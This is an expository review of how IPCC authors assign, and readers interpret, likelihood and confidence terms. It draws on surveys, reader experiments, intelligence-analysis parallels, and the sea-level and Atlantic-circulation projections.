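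In *Textual analysis of the WGI contribution to the AR6*, French researchers counted the terms in Working Group I's 2021 report for the Sixth Assessment. They compared the chapters with the summaries and adjusted some of the counts for chapter length. They searched for lower-case words, partly to exclude table headings. Unlike a count of italicised terms, this kind of search can also pick up "likely" in its everyday sense, so the totals are not directly comparable with those for 2013.

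### What authors say about their choices

Janzwood conducted 14 interviews with authors from four chapters of the land and ocean reports and with members of the IPCC Bureau who train and support authors. Most interviewees treated likelihood and confidence as distinct, as Wüthrich's non-substitutional reading does. One author took the substitutional view that the scales are interchangeable in practice, because "very confident" and "very likely" express similar levels of trust in a finding.

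The team writing a chapter on glaciers had a consistent set of projections that it could analyse statistically, but it gave its findings "medium confidence" instead of a likelihood because the models behind the 100-year projections were relatively simple. One member admitted that the team had not done this consistently and wasn't sure whether it should.

The glacier team followed the rule that likelihood terms require high confidence. In 2013, however, Working Group I had responded to doubts about its climate models by lowering "very likely" to "likely". Readers therefore get a probability for warming but a confidence rating for glaciers, although both teams had enough model results to give a probability and both somewhat distrusted those results. The guidance arguably permits either choice.

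Interviewees also disagreed about whether a likelihood term needs a confidence term beside it. Some wanted both in the same statement. Others thought a likelihood term already implies high confidence, and one argued strongly that combining the terms would confuse writers and readers.

IPCC authors were more united on how to turn evidence and agreement into confidence, but they relied on a rule that isn't in the guidance. Most treated the nine-cell grid as a conversion table, in which both "medium evidence, medium agreement" and "limited evidence, high agreement" become "medium confidence". They applied the conversion at different points, however. Some converted every clear case and kept the evidence and agreement terms for ambiguous ones, such as "robust evidence, medium agreement". Others used those terms throughout the chapter and converted them only for the summaries.

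Two interviewees rejected the conversion. They took "robust evidence" to describe the literature and "high confidence" to mean that the authors personally stood behind the finding. Janzwood replies that authors also use their own judgement when deciding what counts as robust evidence, so they are responsible for both ratings.

Only two of the interviewees had worked on a Working Group I report, so the interviews provide little evidence about the authors who use likelihood terms most. Those authors may understand the distinction between the scales differently. Interviews also record how authors explain their choices afterwards, which may differ from how they made them.

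### A survey of Sixth Assessment authors

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed a larger group in 2018, early in the work on the Sixth Assessment. The survey link drew 346 experts, but many skipped questions, and 47% did not give their discipline.

| Discipline | Familiar or very familiar with the guidance | Follow it always or very frequently |
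|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 87% | 81% |
| Earth sciences | 73% | 69% |
| Life sciences | 66% | 52% |
| Social sciences | 64% | 53% |
| Engineering | 64% | 50% |

The gap is wide, but the figures for the physical sciences come from only 16 people. The respondents also chose to answer a survey about uncertainty language, so IPCC authors in general may be less familiar with the guidance. Experts from different disciplines gave it similar ratings for clarity and usefulness, so the scientists who used it less didn't find it noticeably less clear. They may have had less occasion to use it.

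The respondents also assigned confidence levels to seven of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement. In line with the guidance, they gave higher ratings when the evidence was more robust and agreement was greater. Evidence affected their ratings more than agreement did, and agreement made more difference when the evidence was robust. The guidance doesn't specify how much weight authors should give to each.

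Only 4% of authors declined to assign a confidence level for "medium evidence, medium agreement", where the guidance gives no specific instruction. For "robust evidence, low agreement", 14% declined, although the guidance allows a confidence level there when possible. Authors appear to have applied a common-sense rule in the first case and to have hesitated in the second because evidence was strong but agreement was low.

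A further result suggests that IPCC authors may not keep the two scales fully separate. Kause and colleagues asked IPCC authors what range of probabilities best represented "likely" or "very unlikely" when combined with either high or medium confidence. Respondents gave wider ranges with medium confidence, although the official range for each term is the same at every confidence level. Their ranges were also wider when the terms appeared in sentences from an IPCC report than when they appeared alone, and agreed only partly with the official ranges.

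The wording of the question may have contributed to this. Someone who is asked which numbers best represent a whole finding could reasonably allow for doubts about the evidence, even if they would exclude those doubts when choosing a likelihood term for their own chapter.

The survey has an advantage over the counts because all respondents rated the same combinations. But they were given the ratings of evidence and agreement, and producing those ratings is a large part of the work in a real assessment. A stricter test would give several teams the same papers and compare the confidence levels they reached.

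### From technical summary to policy summary

Each working group's report also has a technical summary, which is longer and more detailed than the Summary for Policymakers. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) studied how claims change from the technical summary to the Summary for Policymakers, and from there to the press. They used large language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six Assessment Reports and ten American and British news outlets.

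At both stages, the claims moved towards the more severe end of what the source reported but stayed within the IPCC's ranges. For example, if a technical summary gives a range for sea level rise, the shorter text might emphasise the upper end. Galiani and colleagues attribute most of the shift to this kind of emphasis, less to what they call uncertainty compression, and almost none to the selection of worst-case emissions scenarios.

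*Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, by the IPCC critic Pielke, describes uncertainty compression as the removal of terms such as "very likely" and reports that it was a consistent but secondary effect. Pielke puts the shift in severity between the IPCC's two summaries at 4 to 13% of the largest possible shift, with the peak in 2007. The models scored each pair from −2 to +2, so 13% is an average of about 0.26 points.

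The scoring is the main reason for caution. Pielke names the models as GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models' scores showed a shift in the same direction, although Gemini's were lower. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts, because such models learn from much of the same text and may share errors. *AI sees climate change as "hotter" than experts do* (Tamang, 2025) describes a study in which researchers gave GPT-family models statements from the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report and asked how confident they were in each. The models frequently overestimated climate impacts compared with the IPCC's ratings, and more so when told to answer as climate scientists. A model that compares two texts may make the same error about both, and much of the error would then cancel out, but this isn't guaranteed.

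Missing terms are also hard to interpret. "Likely" was not yet a calibrated term in 1990, and the current rules allow authors to omit some terms. A score that treated every missing term as a loss would count some permitted omissions as errors. The study is also a working paper, and its data files were not yet available when Pielke wrote about it.

A claim has to appear in both texts to form a matched pair, so the pairs can't show which findings were left out of the summary. The disappearance of low-certainty findings that Janzwood observed is therefore a separate effect. Pielke goes too far in concluding that the study by Galiani and colleagues refutes the idea that climate scientists understate their results, because they took the technical summary as their starting point and could not test whether it was too cautious.

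### What training could fix

Some problems are plain mistakes. The land report states that large shifts in land use "will likely be necessary" to sustain growth in food production, but "likely" has no apparent probability attached. One author told Janzwood that they often had to write a phrase such as "it is expected that" where "likely" would have been natural. Some chapters rate evidence without agreement, or agreement without evidence. Interviewees blamed this on haste and poor training.

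A more serious problem is that some teams wrote their sections without uncertainty terms and added them once they knew which findings would go into the executive summary. One author was strongly encouraged to end each section with a sentence containing such a term. Teams can then end up adding a rating to a conclusion they have already settled on, without using it to reach that conclusion.

Training and supervision could reduce both problems. Interviewees who had worked on earlier assessments found the presentations at authors' meetings much improved, but several wanted exercises based on their own chapters. Janzwood also suggests appointing an additional review editor to monitor uncertainty language. He recommends that authors rate findings from the beginning and revise the ratings as they assess more evidence.

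Applying the scales consistently would take time, and most authors work on IPCC reports in addition to their normal jobs. One interviewee said that the special reports, which have short deadlines, showed "the implementation of the guidelines under pressure". This pressure is unlikely to ease. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, cites an estimate that the number of studies in an IPCC assessment, as a share of the indexed climate literature, fell from 60% in the first report to about 15% in the sixth. He expects AI tools to help authors search and sort this literature. But he argues that the tools can't yet judge a study's quality or weigh conflicting results, which authors have to do before they can rate confidence.

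More training would not settle disputes that come from the guidance itself. Trainers can explain what "likely" means, but the guidance is less clear on whether a team with simple models should weaken a likelihood term or switch to the confidence scale, and on how to convert "robust evidence, medium agreement" into a confidence level. One interviewee asked where "established fact" ends and "very high confidence" begins. Trainers would have to invent their own answers, which could differ. Janzwood's clarifications would settle some of these points.

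Janzwood wants each chapter team to start by setting its own rules for converting evidence and agreement into confidence, then follow them throughout and publish them in the chapter. Readers could then check a rating against those rules. The same rating could still mean different things in two chapters, but readers could see the difference.

Miersch and colleagues find that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement that nobody else could replicate. They propose a more uniform procedure for assessing evidence from quantitative studies of how well past climate policies worked. IPCC authors would base their ratings on systematic reviews, so that another team could follow the same steps from the studies to the rating. Where no such reviews exist, authors would use simpler intermediate steps, and their ratings would depend more on judgement.

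## Do readers keep likelihood and confidence apart?

Even if all IPCC author teams chose their terms in the same way, readers could still misunderstand them. A reader might misjudge a probability, such as by taking "very likely" to mean about 70%. Or a reader might mix up the two scales, such as by treating a "likely" outcome as less probable because the authors had only medium confidence in it.

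These errors need different remedies. Printing numbers beside the likelihood terms may help readers get the probabilities right, but readers would still need an explanation of the confidence terms. The two errors can also produce the same answer. Someone who puts the chance of a "very unlikely (medium confidence)" outcome at 30% may have been influenced by the confidence term or may have read "very unlikely" too loosely. To tell which, researchers have to change one term and keep the other fixed. Most of the experiments have tested likelihood terms alone.

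### How readers translate likelihood terms into numbers

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how members of the public read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences containing a likelihood term and gave, for each one, a best estimate of the probability the IPCC authors meant and the lowest and highest values they could have meant.

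The volunteers were in four groups:

- The control group received no explanation of the terms.
- The translation group saw the IPCC's table of terms and could reopen it at any time with a click.
- The wide group saw the IPCC's range printed next to the term in each sentence.
- The narrow group saw a smaller range from within the IPCC's range, 5 or 10 percentage points wide.

When the sentence contained no numbers, people's estimates were too close to the middle of the scale, especially for "very unlikely". The table shows the median best estimates, with the control and translation groups combined in one column and the wide and narrow groups in the other.

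| Term | IPCC range | Median without numbers in the sentence | Median with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Among readers who saw the terms without numbers, the median probability estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", although the IPCC's upper limits are 33% and 10%. In a sentence about past temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere, a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

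Giving people the IPCC's table helped only slightly. In the control group, 3% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%, compared with 6% in the translation group, which had the table. This criterion is strict, because an answer of 85 to 98% fails it, but people's best estimates were often wrong too. Across all the terms, 53% of best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range when the sentence contained no numbers. That figure was still high, at 41%, when the sentence gave the range right beside the word.

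The wording of the sentences could have contributed to the errors. Budescu and colleagues rewrote four of the IPCC's sentences to balance the terms, and some of the new versions contained double negatives, which people can easily misread. One stated that heat waves are "very unlikely" not to become more frequent. However, the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term, and one of the "very unlikely" sentences was a plain statement about ocean circulation.

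In a 2012 follow-up study, the same three researchers again found that readers took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the terms helped people regardless of their views on climate change. In 2014, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, reported the same misreading among lay readers in 25 samples, covering 24 countries and 17 languages. Numbers beside the terms again improved readers' estimates.

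The 2009 experiment also showed that readers notice how precise a printed range is. The narrow group's own ranges for "very likely" were typically 11 percentage points wide, compared with 23 in the wide group. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggested that authors adjust the range to the evidence for each finding. One finding might be "likely (66–85%)" and another, on which scientists agree more, "likely (80–90%)". Budescu (2016) repeated this advice to the IPCC, writing that if "likely" meant 60 to 85% by default, authors should be free to print 65 to 75% where their data supported it.

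This would convey some information about the evidence without a confidence term, but it would not identify the source of the uncertainty, and a narrow range could give a false impression of precision. None of the 13 sentences in the 2009 experiment contained a confidence term, so the results don't show whether readers conflate likelihood and confidence.

### How a confidence term changes the probability

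Many complaints that the IPCC's terms confuse people come from commentators who have not tested readers. One example is Jon Turney's *Medium confusion* (Future Earth, 2014), which discusses a passage on tipping points in Working Group II's summary. According to the passage, the precise levels of climate change that would trigger tipping points remain uncertain, but the risk of crossing them rises with temperature. It ends with "medium confidence", and Turney couldn't tell whether that rating applied to the uncertainty about the levels or to the rise in risk.

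He was one careful reader, so his difficulty doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does illustrate a confusion other than conflation. A reader may know that confidence isn't a probability and still not know which claim the authors are rating. Turney also quotes an informed opinion, rather than an experimental result, from James Painter, who studies how journalists report climate risk. Painter found the probabilities easier to understand than the confidence levels but thought readers needed both.

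*Uncertainty* describes an apparent mix-up at the 2021 meeting where governments approved Working Group I's summary. Saudi Arabia's delegate argued that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely", not "very likely". In the summary, a "main driver" meant something that caused more than 50% of a change, so the figure was a share of the change, not a probability. The delegate may have understood this, since the chapter describes such interventions as a way to slow the meeting down.

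In their 2018 survey of IPCC authors, Kause and colleagues kept the likelihood term the same and changed only the confidence term, so the answers show the effect of the confidence term.

The authors' probability ranges were about 3 percentage points wider when confidence was medium instead of high. Both ends of the range also moved towards 50%, so medium confidence made a "very unlikely" outcome seem more probable and a "likely" outcome less probable. Lower precision alone would have moved the two ends apart. The table shows how many of their ranges fell within the IPCC's official range for the term.

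| | With high confidence | With medium confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | 42% | 20% |

This is good evidence that a confidence term can change how even IPCC authors read a likelihood term. The size of the effect is less certain, because each author saw both confidence levels and the comparison may have prompted them to give different answers. The effect of context is also unclear. The abstract reports wider ranges for terms in IPCC sentences than for terms on their own, but the average ranges in the results are 19 percentage points in sentences and 21 on their own. The results also don't show how ministers or civil servants would answer. They probably know the guidance less well than IPCC authors, but they may also pay less attention to the confidence term.

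### Three ways to read "very unlikely (medium confidence)"

One sentence in the survey stated with medium confidence that the average global temperature for 2016–2035 was "very unlikely" to be more than 1.5 °C above the 1850–1900 level. Suppose a reader knows that "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10% and uses 10%. The reader takes medium confidence to mean 50%, as it did under the IPCC's 2005 guidance. The table shows what could happen next, with "likely" at 66% for comparison.

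| What the reader does with "medium confidence" | "Very unlikely" (10%) becomes | "Likely" (66%) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 10% | 66% |
| Multiplies the probability by 50% | 5% | 33% |
| Averages the probability with 50% | 30% | 58% |

Multiplying likelihood by confidence gives a strange result for "very unlikely" outcomes. When the authors are less than fully confident that an outcome is improbable, the reader considers it even less probable. Multiplying also moves a "likely" outcome to the edge of "unlikely".

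Averaging is easier to defend. Someone who isn't sure whether to trust an analysis could calculate

probability = c × p + (1 − c) × q,

where c is the chance that the analysis is sound, p is the probability it gives, and q is the probability the reader would use if the analysis were worthless. With c at 50%, averaging means setting q to 50%, while multiplying means setting q to zero, as if the outcome could happen only if the analysis were right. A reader who had other grounds for a probability of 20% would get 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%.

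This is a reasonable way to use an unreliable source, but the IPCC doesn't supply the numbers it requires. Confidence terms have had no numerical values since 2010, so readers have to invent c, and the finding doesn't give q. Readers may also count the same doubt twice. IPCC authors sometimes weaken a likelihood term because they don't fully trust their models, as they did with the warming projections in 2013. If readers then adjust the probability again because of a confidence term, the result is too close to 50%.

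The survey results suggest that respondents didn't usually multiply likelihood by confidence, because multiplying would have lowered the range for "very unlikely", and the range rose. The answers for "likely" don't show which method respondents used, because both multiplying and averaging would have lowered them. Some individuals may still have multiplied, or ignored the confidence term.

Both errors push people's estimates towards 50%. In the 2009 experiment, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33% even without a confidence term. Printing "0–10%" beside the words could lower that estimate, but readers would still have to decide how to interpret "medium confidence".

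### Evidence from intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts have a similar problem, because they often have to tell a government both how probable something is and how good their information is. US agencies have confidence levels for the second purpose. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) discusses the 2002 US intelligence assessment, in which analysts stated with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. This could have meant that the finding was about 90% likely to be true, or that most analysts thought it was more likely true than false, perhaps with a probability of 60%. There was little discussion at the time of which meaning was correct.

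In a later case, a president treated the two judgments separately. In 2007, analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but they couldn't find the other facilities such a programme would need. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, recalled that he so presented the finding to President George W. Bush with low confidence. Bush decided not to attack, because his policy required an imminent threat and a low-confidence finding made an attack hard to justify. Under the IPCC's high-confidence rule, Hayden could not have reported the high probability. This is one participant's recollection, and it shows only that a decision maker can use both judgments.

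Friedman and Zeckhauser think "confidence" covers too much to be useful as a single rating. They divide it into three parts:

- how reliable the available evidence is;
- how far reasonable people could disagree about the probability;
- how much the probability could change if analysts continued to investigate.

The first two resemble the IPCC's evidence and agreement. The third is close to resilience, which is how Winsberg interprets the IPCC's confidence scale.

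They tested these distinctions on 223 national security professionals at the US National War College, who read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In the hostage scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at either 60% or 75%. The next sentence described the amount of reliable evidence, the disagreement among the analysts, and whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment. The researchers varied each of these details at random.

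All of them affected how participants judged the proposed actions. For instance, the prospect of new information had its largest effect on whether people wanted to gather more information before acting. If the analysts expected their assessment could change, people favoured waiting whether or not the analysts disagreed, with average ratings of 5.3 and 5.2 on a seven-point scale. If the assessment was unlikely to change, disagreement made more difference, with an average of 5.0 when it was substantial and 4.3 when there was little.

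This suggests that professionals can use information about the evidence as well as a probability. It doesn't show that they keep the two apart, because the experimenters didn't ask them what probability they had in mind after reading everything. Someone who read "75%" and "little reliable evidence" might have lowered the probability to 60% and been less willing to approve the raid for that reason. The results for waiting are harder to explain this way, since a single adjusted probability wouldn't include the value of further investigation.

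In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated each of the three parts of confidence on a five-point scale. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences followed consistent patterns across questions. People without special training could therefore tell the parts apart when researchers described them in full sentences, but readers get much less help from the label "medium confidence" alone.

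More direct evidence comes from experiments that Daniel Irwin and David Mandel published in 2023, in which intelligence analysts and other readers both mixed up probability and confidence. Confidence terms affected people's probability estimates more than the width of their ranges, although a rating of the evidence should mainly have affected the width. This agrees with the shift towards 50% in the survey of IPCC authors.

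To avoid such confusion, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the US intelligence agencies' standards for analysis, forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence. An analyst couldn't write "very unlikely (medium confidence)" but could explain the confidence level in the next sentence.

The case for this rule is plausible, but the experiments described here don't establish that it works. Kause and colleagues put the likelihood and confidence terms together and found that the confidence term changed people's probability estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser put the probability and the information about the evidence in separate sentences, and people made sensible use of both. But the studies also used different readers, wording and questions, so the separate sentences may not explain the different results. A proper test would give comparable groups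 the same finding, with the terms together for one group and in separate sentences for the other, and ask each group for a probability.

The rule could also make it easier for journalists to quote a likelihood without its confidence level, since "very unlikely" might appear in one sentence and "medium confidence" in the next. The IPCC's brackets at least keep the two terms together, although they don't help readers understand how the terms relate.

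### Wide ranges can seem less certain

People judge how sure scientists are by the width of a prediction as well as by the confidence terms. *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments on this.

In the first five, a total of 923 people from the UK, Norway and the United States compared forecasts from teams of climate scientists. One team might predict warming of 1.1 to 6.4 °C and another 2.2 to 5.4 °C. The wider range contains the narrower one, so it is at least as likely to be correct, but it gives less information about what will happen.

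Most people thought the wide range conveyed more uncertainty, a reasonable reading of the question. But when the researchers asked which range was more likely or more certain to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide one, and about 25% chose the narrow one. Across both kinds of question, 45% of the answers treated the narrow range as more certain and 26% the wide range. Telling people that the warming varied between countries, which gave them a reason for a wide range, made no clear difference.

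In the sixth experiment, Løhre and colleagues explained to 105 students in Oslo that a wide range can be seen either as a sign of uncertainty or as more certain to be correct, using forecasts of 20 to 60 cm and 30 to 50 cm of sea level rise. The students found the first interpretation slightly more intuitive, by an average of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Students who were better with numbers did not differ clearly from the rest.

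These findings are a problem for any scheme in which authors have more confidence in less precise estimates. With Helgeson, Bradley and Hill's nested sets, for example, authors might report both "at most 10% (medium confidence)" and "at most 33% (high confidence)" for the same outcome. Many readers may think the scientists behind the 10% limit know more, and treat that limit as more reliable.

The IPCC authors surveyed also gave wider ranges when confidence was lower. Kause and colleagues contrast this with the suggestion that wider ranges go with higher confidence. The two are compatible, because the nested sets compare a precise and a vague statement based on the same evidence, whereas the survey asked what one term meant when the evidence was weaker. Still, a reader used to linking low confidence with wide ranges would have to learn the opposite pattern to use nested sets correctly.

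The same difficulty affects authors who use a single scale and widen a range to allow for doubts about their models. The wider range is more likely to contain the true value, but the public may take it as a sign that the authors know less. The public would be partly right, since the authors widened the range to account for what they didn't know.

Adding a likelihood or confidence term to a range may reduce the problem. IPCC findings usually include one, but the participants in these experiments saw only the ranges. Løhre and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which most people recognised that a wide range with a 90% probability was more certain than a narrow one with a 50% probability. That study used numbers, and the words "high confidence" may not work as well. These experiments also used ranges of temperature and sea level, so the results may not apply to ranges of probability, which are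 harder to picture.

One remedy would be to print a narrow and a wide range together, much as Helgeson, Bradley and Hill recommend. Readers could then see that the scientists had made both statements and that one range lay inside the other. Løhre and colleagues warn that this would make a complicated subject harder to follow, and suggest that a graph might show both ranges more simply.

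## Reporting severe outcomes that are poorly understood

The choice between a narrow and a wide range matters most when the values at the far end would be disastrous and the evidence about them is weak. The three views of the scales also differ most over these cases. Supporters of separate scales can report the outcome and rate the evidence as low, but those who want a single scale have to give the outcome a probability or admit that the question is open.

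The 2010 guidance is hard to follow when a severe outcome is poorly understood. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that risk depends on consequences as well as probability, and they encourage authors to report improbable outcomes whose effects would be large, lasting, widespread or irreversible. But the high-confidence rule usually prevents authors from giving such an outcome a likelihood. A team may still report it with low confidence, since a possible disaster surely counts as an area of major concern, but the finding would lack the probability needed to calculate risk.

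### Sea level in the Fourth Assessment

Scientists faced this problem before the guidance existed. Most of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves at its edge hold it back. If warming destroys the shelves, the ice behind them could flow into the sea much faster. John Mercer warned of this in 1978 and wrote that nobody could know whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

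*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces how the IPCC has described the danger since then.

| Report | What the IPCC said about rapid ice loss from Antarctica by about 2100 |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Unlikely |
| 1995 | Low likelihood, although lack of knowledge makes the risk hard to quantify |
| 2001 | Very unlikely |
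| 2007 | Likelihood of faster ice flow cannot be assessed |
| 2013 | Would add no more than several tenths of a metre (medium confidence) |
| 2019 | Could raise sea level above the likely range (low confidence) |
| 2021 | Could contribute to more than one additional metre under high emissions; no probability given |

The IPCC was most reassuring in 2001. Researchers then published observations that the existing ice-sheet models could not explain, and the Fourth Assessment could not determine whether the flow of ice would speed up, slow down or stay the same.

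They therefore gave neither a best estimate nor a likely range for sea level. Their summary table, which the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2007) reprinted, gave only the spread of model results for 2090–2099 compared with 1980–1999. The spread was 0.18–0.38 m for the lowest emissions and 0.26–0.59 m for the highest. They noted in the column heading that these ranges excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and added in the text that larger values were possible. In the chapter, they calculated that faster flow might add up to 0.17 m under the highest emissions, which would have raised the top of the range to 0.76 m, but they presented this as an illustration and left it out of the totals.

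Many journalists missed the column heading. Some reported that the IPCC had cut its projection from 88 to 59 cm, and others gave the new figure as 43 cm. RealClimate called all of these reports incorrect. Their readers would have taken the change as good news, when the IPCC had withdrawn its earlier assurance about the ice. Scienceline's *The Iceflow Cometh* (2007), however, opened with the missing ice flow and reported that many scientists thought the IPCC had underestimated the threat to coastal cities. RealClimate (2008) compared the headline figure with a simple statistical model by Stefan Rahmstorf, which gave a rise of 0.5 to 1.4 m by 2100.

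According to Kopp and colleagues, some specialists called it courageous of the IPCC to withhold a likely range that the science could not support, while others thought it confusing to include some ice processes and leave out the rest. Kopp and colleagues suspect that some users planned with the published ranges alone. The United Kingdom's 2009 assessment did better by comparing the IPCC's ranges and illustration of faster ice flow with its own high-end scenario, which it recommended for contingency planning.

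### The Sixth Assessment's two projections

In 2021 the IPCC published likely ranges for sea level rise, together with a figure for rise outside those ranges. The table shows the figures from the report's *Summary for Policymakers*, measured from the average sea level of 1995–2014.

| Emissions | Rise by 2100 | Rise by 2150 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.28–0.55 m | 0.37–0.86 m | Likely, medium confidence |
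| Low | 0.32–0.62 m | 0.46–0.99 m | Likely, medium confidence |
| Intermediate | 0.44–0.76 m | 0.66–1.33 m | Likely, medium confidence |
| Very high | 0.63–1.01 m | 0.98–1.88 m | Likely, medium confidence |
| Very high, with ice-sheet instability | Approaching 2 m | Approaching 5 m | Low confidence; "cannot be ruled out" |

The authors built the likely ranges from two projects, each of which had compared or combined several ice-sheet models and produced a probability distribution for sea level. They took the lower of the two 17th percentiles as the bottom of the range and the higher of the two 83rd percentiles as the top. For example, if one project had given 0.6 to 0.9 m and the other 0.7 to 1.0 m, the published range would have been 0.6 to 1.0 m. A range built this way has a probability of at least 66% under both distributions, so the authors could call it likely.

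For the low-confidence projection they added two more distributions. One came from a single Antarctic model that includes marine ice cliff instability, in which tall ice cliffs collapse once the ice shelves in front of them are gone. The other came from a formal survey of ice-sheet experts. The authors found limited evidence and low agreement about cliff instability, and possibly about other processes the experts considered. A dashed curve in the summary shows the 83rd percentile of the resulting projections under very high emissions. At least one of the four distributions leaves a 17% chance of a higher rise, so the curve isn't a worst case.

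Neither projection fully fits the 2010 guidance. The likely ranges have only medium confidence, which breaks the co-chairs' version of the high-confidence rule. The upper case rests partly on limited evidence with low agreement, and authors are supposed to print only those summary terms in such cases. The IPCC instead printed "low confidence", which at least gave readers a familiar label.

The ratings also run the opposite way from those that Helgeson, Bradley and Hill proposed. In their scheme, authors gain confidence by widening a range, whereas here the wider projection has the lower confidence. If sea level will probably rise by less than 1.01 m, it will also probably rise by less than 2 m, so confidence in the second claim can't be lower than confidence in the first. "Low confidence" makes sense only as a rating of the science behind the added processes, and planners would be wrong to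 take it to mean that 2 m is an unreliable upper limit.

The likely ranges also have a condition that is easy to miss. Kopp and colleagues, several of whom helped write the sea-level chapter, explain that "likely" describes the contribution of the processes included in those ranges. If cliff instability turns out to be real, the chance of a rise between 0.63 and 1.01 m under very high emissions could be well below 66%.

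### What "cannot be ruled out" means

"Cannot be ruled out" means that the evidence doesn't exclude an outcome, which is compatible with a probability of 0.1% or of 15%. The phrase is on neither the likelihood scale nor the confidence scale. The IPCC used similar wording in 2007, when it wrote that larger values "cannot be excluded". The Sixth Assessment added a size, a date and a physical explanation of how the outcome could come about.

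The same summary uses the phrase with two different confidence ratings. It states with high confidence that strongly increased Antarctic melting cannot be ruled out, but it attaches low confidence to a sea level rise approaching 2 m, which would depend on such melting. These ratings are consistent because the first applies to the claim that the melting cannot be ruled out, and the second applies to the projection of how far the sea would rise. Readers have to work this out from where the brackets are placed.

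The summary also calls such events "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", which a footnote defines as outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known". According to Kopp and colleagues, "not well known" is the important part of this definition for sea level. Most readers will see only "low-likelihood" and conclude that the IPCC has judged the probability to be small. The guidance forbids authors to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know the probability, in order to prevent a very similar mistake.

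### Two ratings for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation carries warm surface water north, where it sinks and returns south as cold deep water. The IPCC expects that a collapse would cause drying in Europe and weaken monsoons in Africa and Asia. In its 2019 ocean report, the IPCC called a collapse this century "very unlikely" and gave that finding medium confidence. In 2021 it kept the confidence level but dropped the likelihood term, writing that there was "medium confidence that there will not be an abrupt collapse before 2100".

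*Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, 2025) explains the change. Earlier IPCC reports had called a collapse very unlikely because it didn't occur in the model projections. By 2021 the IPCC had concluded that errors in the models tend to make the simulated circulation too stable. The models also leave out the growing flow of meltwater from Greenland.

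This is a hard case for Dethier's rule. The authors knew that the errors made the finding look stronger than it was, so under the rule they would have weakened "very unlikely" to "unlikely". But "unlikely" still means a probability of at most 33%, and they may not have been able to defend any such limit. Dropping the likelihood term was more cautious, and the high-confidence rule requires it.

However, the change left readers with much less information about how probable a collapse is. "Very unlikely" meant a probability of at most 10%. The new sentence gives no number, and a reader who still takes "medium confidence" to mean 50% could infer that a collapse is as probable as not. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, reports that the IPCC considers a collapse before 2100 "unlikely". The site may have used the word in its everyday sense, but on the IPCC's scale it expresses a probability that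 the 2021 summary did not give.

The IPCC followed the guidance's advice to rate an event and its consequences separately. It wrote that a collapse of the circulation, if it occurred, would "very likely" cause abrupt shifts in regional weather patterns and the water cycle. It also had high confidence that the circulation would weaken this century but low confidence in how much. Climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026) notes that models differ even in the circulation they start with, which is very strong in some and very weak in others.

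A planner also needs to know what counts as a collapse. The IPCC uses "abrupt" to mean taking a few decades or less. Drijfhout and colleagues examined model runs that continue beyond 2100 and found that the deep northern part of the circulation shut down in all nine models with high emissions and in two of nine runs with low emissions. They don't consider these shutdowns abrupt. The IPCC's sentence could therefore turn out to be correct even if, by 2100, the circulation were on its way to shutting down.

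The size of the decline also matters, because an 80% weakening could be described either as an almost total collapse or as less than a complete one. In *Figure 6.9* of the 2019 report, the IPCC treats a weakening of 80% as an almost total collapse. A press report quoted by Human Progress describes a later study of 34 models under extreme conditions, in which the circulation slowed by 20 to 80% but did not "collapse completely" in any of them.

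### What planners can do with each format

Sea-level projections usually reach engineers through several intermediaries. A regional panel adapts the IPCC's projections to its own coast, an agency turns the panel's report into guidance, and the guidance may recommend a single number. Kopp and colleagues describe this chain and argue that figures and tables get more attention along the way than the text.

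Their best evidence comes from the Fifth Assessment. It gave likely ranges for sea level, with a caveat that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre. The authors of its sea-level chapter took "likely" to mean about 66%. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that used these ranges without help from an IPCC author:

- Four treated the likely range as having a 90% probability, and one used the standard definition of 66 to 100%. None used the meaning that the chapter's authors had intended.
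- Four tried to allow for extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one gave the IPCC's caveat as a reason.

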